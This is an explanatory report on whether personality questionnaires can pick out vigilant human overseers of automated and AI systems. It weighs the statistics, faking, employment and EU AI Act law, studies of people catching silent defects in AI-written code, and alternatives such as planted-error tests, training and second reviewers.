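These figures assume that scores and the quality of people's monitoring are both normally distributed, that the relationship between them has the same form throughout the range, and that "poor" means the worst 30%. If $x$ is an applicant's score in standard deviations above the average and $\rho$ is the correlation, the chance that the applicant is a poor monitor is

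$$P(\text{poor} \mid x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\rho x - 0.524}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value, and 0.524 is the point that separates the worst 30% from the rest. With a correlation of 0.20, the chance of being a poor monitor is about 30% for an average scorer and about 36% for someone at the cut-off. Even an applicant who scores higher than 99% of the others is slightly more likely to be an adequate monitor than a poor one.

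The formula assumes a normal distribution, which may not hold. Rejecting only the most extreme scorers would work better than the formula predicts if a few people hardly ever check machines and say so, but worse if those scorers are mainly people who misread the reversed statements.

The employer cares about how well people actually monitor, so before putting a published correlation into the formula, it should correct for error in the measure of monitoring. It shouldn't correct for error in the questionnaire, because that error affects every decision it makes. With the Monitoring scale's alpha of 0.77, questionnaire error lowers a true correlation of 0.30 to about 0.26, which is between the middle two rows of the table. Nobody has shown that the scale's correlation with monitoring is as high as the value in either row.

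#### When a small gain is worth having

The employer has to attract 200 extra applicants to fill 800 posts this way. If each extra applicant costs £500 to recruit and each of the 1,000 questionnaires costs £5, the total is £105,000, or roughly £5,000 for each poor monitor avoided. That would be well worth paying at a water-treatment plant where one missed fault could poison a town, but not at a firm that checks AI-written product descriptions.

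So a small gain can be worthwhile if missed failures are very costly, applicants are plentiful and nothing cheaper works as well. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If the employer hired at random and gave everyone training that turned one poor monitor in 12 into an adequate one, the share of poor monitors would fall from 30% to 27.5%, the same reduction as from screening, without rejecting anybody. The £5,000 also leaves out the loss to the 120 adequate monitors who missed out on a job.

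### Why screening would work less well in practice

#### Applicants can see the right answers

An applicant for a control room job can easily tell how an employer would want them to respond to "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time". In the 2019 survey, the cutoff for the highest-scoring fifth on the Monitoring scale would have been about 17 out of 25. Someone whose honest score is 19 could get below that by changing three answers by one point each.

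Exaggeration changes the ranking because some applicants exaggerate more than others, so the employer would tend to reject the candid ones. Candour is useful in someone whose job includes reporting that they missed something.

The published statistics come from students and online workers who gained nothing by looking careful, so they don't show how the scale would work when a job depends on the answers. Warnings or disguised questions might reduce faking, but the changed questionnaire would have to be tested again.

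#### Nobody has set a cut-off

Neither the CPRS nor the AICP-R has an established cut-off or norms for professional operators. Rejecting the highest-scoring fifth of applicants requires no norms, but it makes the standard depend on who else applies.

Measurement error makes any cut-off partly arbitrary. The Monitoring scale's alpha implies that if the 1,000 applicants answered a second, equally good version, only about 124 of the 200 rejected the first time would be rejected again. The other 76 would pass even though they had not changed.

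#### Trained staff differ less

Years of training, procedures and selection should make professional operators more alike than students are, which weakens correlations. If $r$ is the correlation in a varied group and $u$ is the spread of scores in a narrower group as a fraction of the spread in the varied one, the correlation in the narrower group is about

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2(1-u^2)}}$$

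If operators' scores are 60% as spread out as students' scores, a correlation of 0.40 among students falls to 0.25 among operators, and one of 0.20 falls to 0.12. Because of this effect, called range restriction, an employer who tests the questionnaire on current staff may underestimate how well it would work with a more varied group of applicants.

Poor monitors may also be rarer among professionals. If only 5% of the 1,000 applicants were poor monitors, the 200 rejected using a questionnaire with a correlation of 0.20 would include about 17 poor monitors and 183 adequate ones. Poor monitors would make up 4.2% of those accepted, compared with 5% of all applicants.

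### Employment-testing law

In the United States, a test can be unlawful even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that if a test excludes a disproportionate number of Black applicants, the employer must show that the test relates to the job. The same principle covers sex, religion and national origin. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it didn't change the statutes, and people can still sue.

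Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a test needs a closer look if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of another's. The employer can then defend the test with evidence of validity, such as a study linking scores to performance on the job. A correlation between scores and what online workers said they would do in a self-driving car would be a weak defence of a test for control room staff.

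Age is the most obvious risk in screening with the CPRS. Leidheiser's older and younger adults differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, so a cut-off that 80% of the younger group passed would let through only about 52% of the older group, a ratio of 0.65. The 1978 guidelines don't cover age, but the ratio shows roughly how large the problem is. The employer would also be excluding older people because of a difference in scores that was not matched by a difference in behaviour in that experiment.

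The groups compared were far apart in age, averaging 18 and 70. An employer would have to check the age gap in scores among its own applicants, and check it separately for the AICP-R, because scores on that scale may not rise with age in the same way.

US law on age is less strict. An employer can defend a test by showing that the test is based on a reasonable factor other than age, and two federal appeals courts have ruled that outside applicants, unlike employees, can't bring this kind of claim under the federal age discrimination statute. European Union law prohibits a neutral-looking practice that puts an age group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer has a legitimate aim and the practice is appropriate and necessary. British law has a similar test. Preventing accidents is clearly a legitimate aim, but a questionnaire is hard to call necessary if it barely changes who gets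 hired and a practical test would do better.

### EU requirements for AI overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and credit decisions. The oversight rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, mentions automation bias by name. Providers must supply the system so that overseers can "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on its output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and monitor, override and stop it.

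This duty requires the provider to enable overseers. The text treats automation bias as a tendency that any overseer might have, and contains no instruction to find overseers who lack it.

Organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Neither article requires a personality test or mentions a complacency score. A low complacency score wouldn't demonstrate competence either, since someone can be keen to monitor a credit-scoring system without knowing how to recognise a wrong credit score.

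The law normally requires two competent people to each confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The original date for the first group was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems on the market before the new dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

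The same amendment softened organisations' more general duty to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development.

It is not clear how an inspector would check that overseers remain aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes effective oversight as difficult to address with traditional compliance testing. Records of errors that overseers caught would be far more convincing evidence than questionnaire scores, which an organisation might be tempted to file because of this difficulty. An overseer who disagrees with a questionnaire statement that monitoring wastes time has shown only that they know the approved answer.

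### Who catches AI errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. In the study, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

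Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which results were available. Skill in Python seemed to help, as beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The correlation with skill was 0.34, but with 36 people its 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.60. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference.

The main question for screening is whether the same people caught both defects. Sixteen people caught only one, and the published totals imply that six caught both and 13 caught neither. If everyone had been equally good at catching defects and only the round had affected their chances, about five would have caught both and 12 neither. The correlation between catching the first defect and the second was only about 0.11, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.43.

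Two defects per person are too few to rule out lasting differences. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, which would hide some of the consistency in each person's performance. Still, an employer who watched these people check one piece of code would have learned little about how they would do on the next.

Participants' confidence ratings didn't help much either. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent on each task was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though finding and fixing a defect itself takes time.

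#### Other traits

Researchers have tried several other traits, with inconsistent results. One is need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people with a greater need for cognition were less likely to follow incorrect AI recommendations. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), however, the trait didn't predict how often people chose to use AI, while favourable attitudes to AI did. The two results are compatible because choosing to use a tool is different from noticing its mistakes.

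Another candidate is actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study involving AI-assisted writing, found that people with higher scores were less accurate at judging whether the AI's output contained errors (odds ratio 0.72). An employer would probably have expected them to be more accurate.

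Knowledge of AI isn't a reliable basis for screening either. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who rated their own AI literacy higher relied more on an assistant, although they rated its competence lower. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), reliance on advice was unrelated to age, gender, education or employment, and only slightly higher among frequent users (r = 0.16). Neither result shows who would catch bad advice, because relying on advice is sensible when the advice is good.

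Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that professional expertise, AI literacy, cognitive profile and how hard the output is to verify all play a part in automation bias. This is a reason to keep studying individual differences, but it doesn't give employers a score to use. For now, the best-supported advice is to choose overseers who know the subject well enough to recognise a mistake.

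### From engine gauges to text, code and agents

In most complacency research, people watch gauges, and a fault is easy to see for anyone who looks in time and has nothing else to do. The coding participants had only one task and no time limit, but missed most of the silent defects. They sometimes failed to look, but more often they failed to see what was wrong or to run a test that would have shown it.

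Even a complacency scale that perfectly measured people's inclination to check would leave much of the variation in who catches bad code unexplained. It should better predict who catches errors that are obvious to anyone who checks, such as the wrong opening hours in an AI-written notice.

Checking an agent's actions is harder still, because the overseer may have to follow dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants who read a long list of the agent's steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors with large consequences. An agent's errors are also harder to identify than an abnormal gauge reading, because the agent may have made a reasonable assumption that the user doesn't share.

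The gauge experiments are more useful as a guide to the conditions that affect complacency. There is no obvious reason why heavy workload would matter less for someone approving an AI agent's actions than for someone monitoring an engine. The closest laboratory equivalent to reviewing AI output is probably the research on automated diagnosis, in which people looked up readings to verify a recommendation.

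In the life-support simulation, one early failure had a lasting effect on how carefully people checked, but this result may not transfer to people overseeing AI. In the coding study, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, the drop suggests that someone who has just seen an AI system fail may soon go back to trusting it.

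### Alternatives to a questionnaire

#### A test with planted errors

An employer could give applicants a sample of the real work with some errors planted in it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts did a similar task, reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They identified 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Both figures matter, because an applicant who rejected everything would catch every error. In a job where 5% of the system's outputs were wrong, experts with these rates would be right in only about 19% of their objections. The rest would be false alarms, which take time to resolve and may lead colleagues to ignore the overseer.

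A test that asks applicants to find errors is much harder to fake than a questionnaire, because they can't pretend to have found one. It measures skill as well as inclination, and it is easier to defend as relevant to the job. Its main weakness is that people do their best when they know someone is testing them. An applicant may read every line during the test but skim after six months in the job, and only errors planted in ordinary work would reveal that.

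A short test would also be unreliable, for the same reason as an experiment with only a few staged failures. Twenty coding tasks with silent defects would take about 2 to 3.5 hours at the speeds in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, and the test would also need tasks without defects. Checking short texts would be quicker. Everyone should get the same errors, chosen after a trial to remove those that nearly everyone catches or misses.

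#### Training that includes failures

Training has the advantage of helping current employees. Bahner and colleagues found that people who had seen an aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly. Extra practice alone did little in the flight simulations.

Training with AI errors looks promising but has less evidence behind it. In the coding study, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they caught rose from 28% to 51%. Twelve people caught a defect only in the second round and four only in the first. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The study also had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

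*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a larger trial in programming classes, covering 2,636 sessions. The system inserted small, realistic bugs into AI-generated code and gave students feedback, so that reviewing the code became a normal part of using AI. An employer could do the same with its own documents or code, but it should tell staff that it plants errors and remove any they miss before the work reaches a customer.

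Given the coding result after visible failures, one training session is unlikely to be enough. Short exercises every few weeks seem likely to work better than a one-day course at the start, though nobody appears to have compared the two for AI overseers.

#### Changing the work or the system

Adding better automatic checks would make some silent defects obvious without relying on anyone's vigilance. Participants in the coding study readily noticed defects that failed the automatic checks. The gauge experiments suggest that giving overseers fewer other tasks to do at the same time should also help.

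A second reviewer is another option. If two reviewers each caught 44% of errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch about 69%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some errors are hard for everybody and each reviewer may leave the work to the other. The pair would also object to about 19% of correct outputs, compared with 10% for one reviewer.

Redesigned displays have a weaker record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Romeo and Conti likewise conclude that explanations often fail to improve decisions, and that the most promising approach is to get users to verify the output themselves. Prompts that make people stop and think are one way to try this, but *An Experimental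 Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* found few statistically significant differences between the prompts it compared. An employer should therefore measure how many errors staff catch before and after any redesign, not just ask whether they like it.

### A checklist for a proposed screening programme

A manager who receives a proposal to screen operators or AI overseers could ask the vendor or the personnel department these questions:

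- Will the score decide who gets a job, who gets which post or who gets training, and is there evidence for that particular use?
- Did scores predict observed monitoring or errors caught, in people doing similar work, and how wide is the confidence interval?
- Did the people in that study know that a job depended on their answers?
- Where does the cut-off come from, and how many people would fall on the other side of it if they took the test again?
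- Out of 1,000 applicants, how many poor monitors and how many adequate ones would the programme reject?
- How do pass rates differ by age, sex, ethnicity and disability, and do the groups also differ in how well they monitor?
- Does the score add anything to a test of the skills needed to recognise an error?
- Would a work sample, training with failures, a lighter workload or better automatic checks prevent more missed errors for the same money?
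- After a year, who will compare the scores with what people caught, and what result would end the programme?
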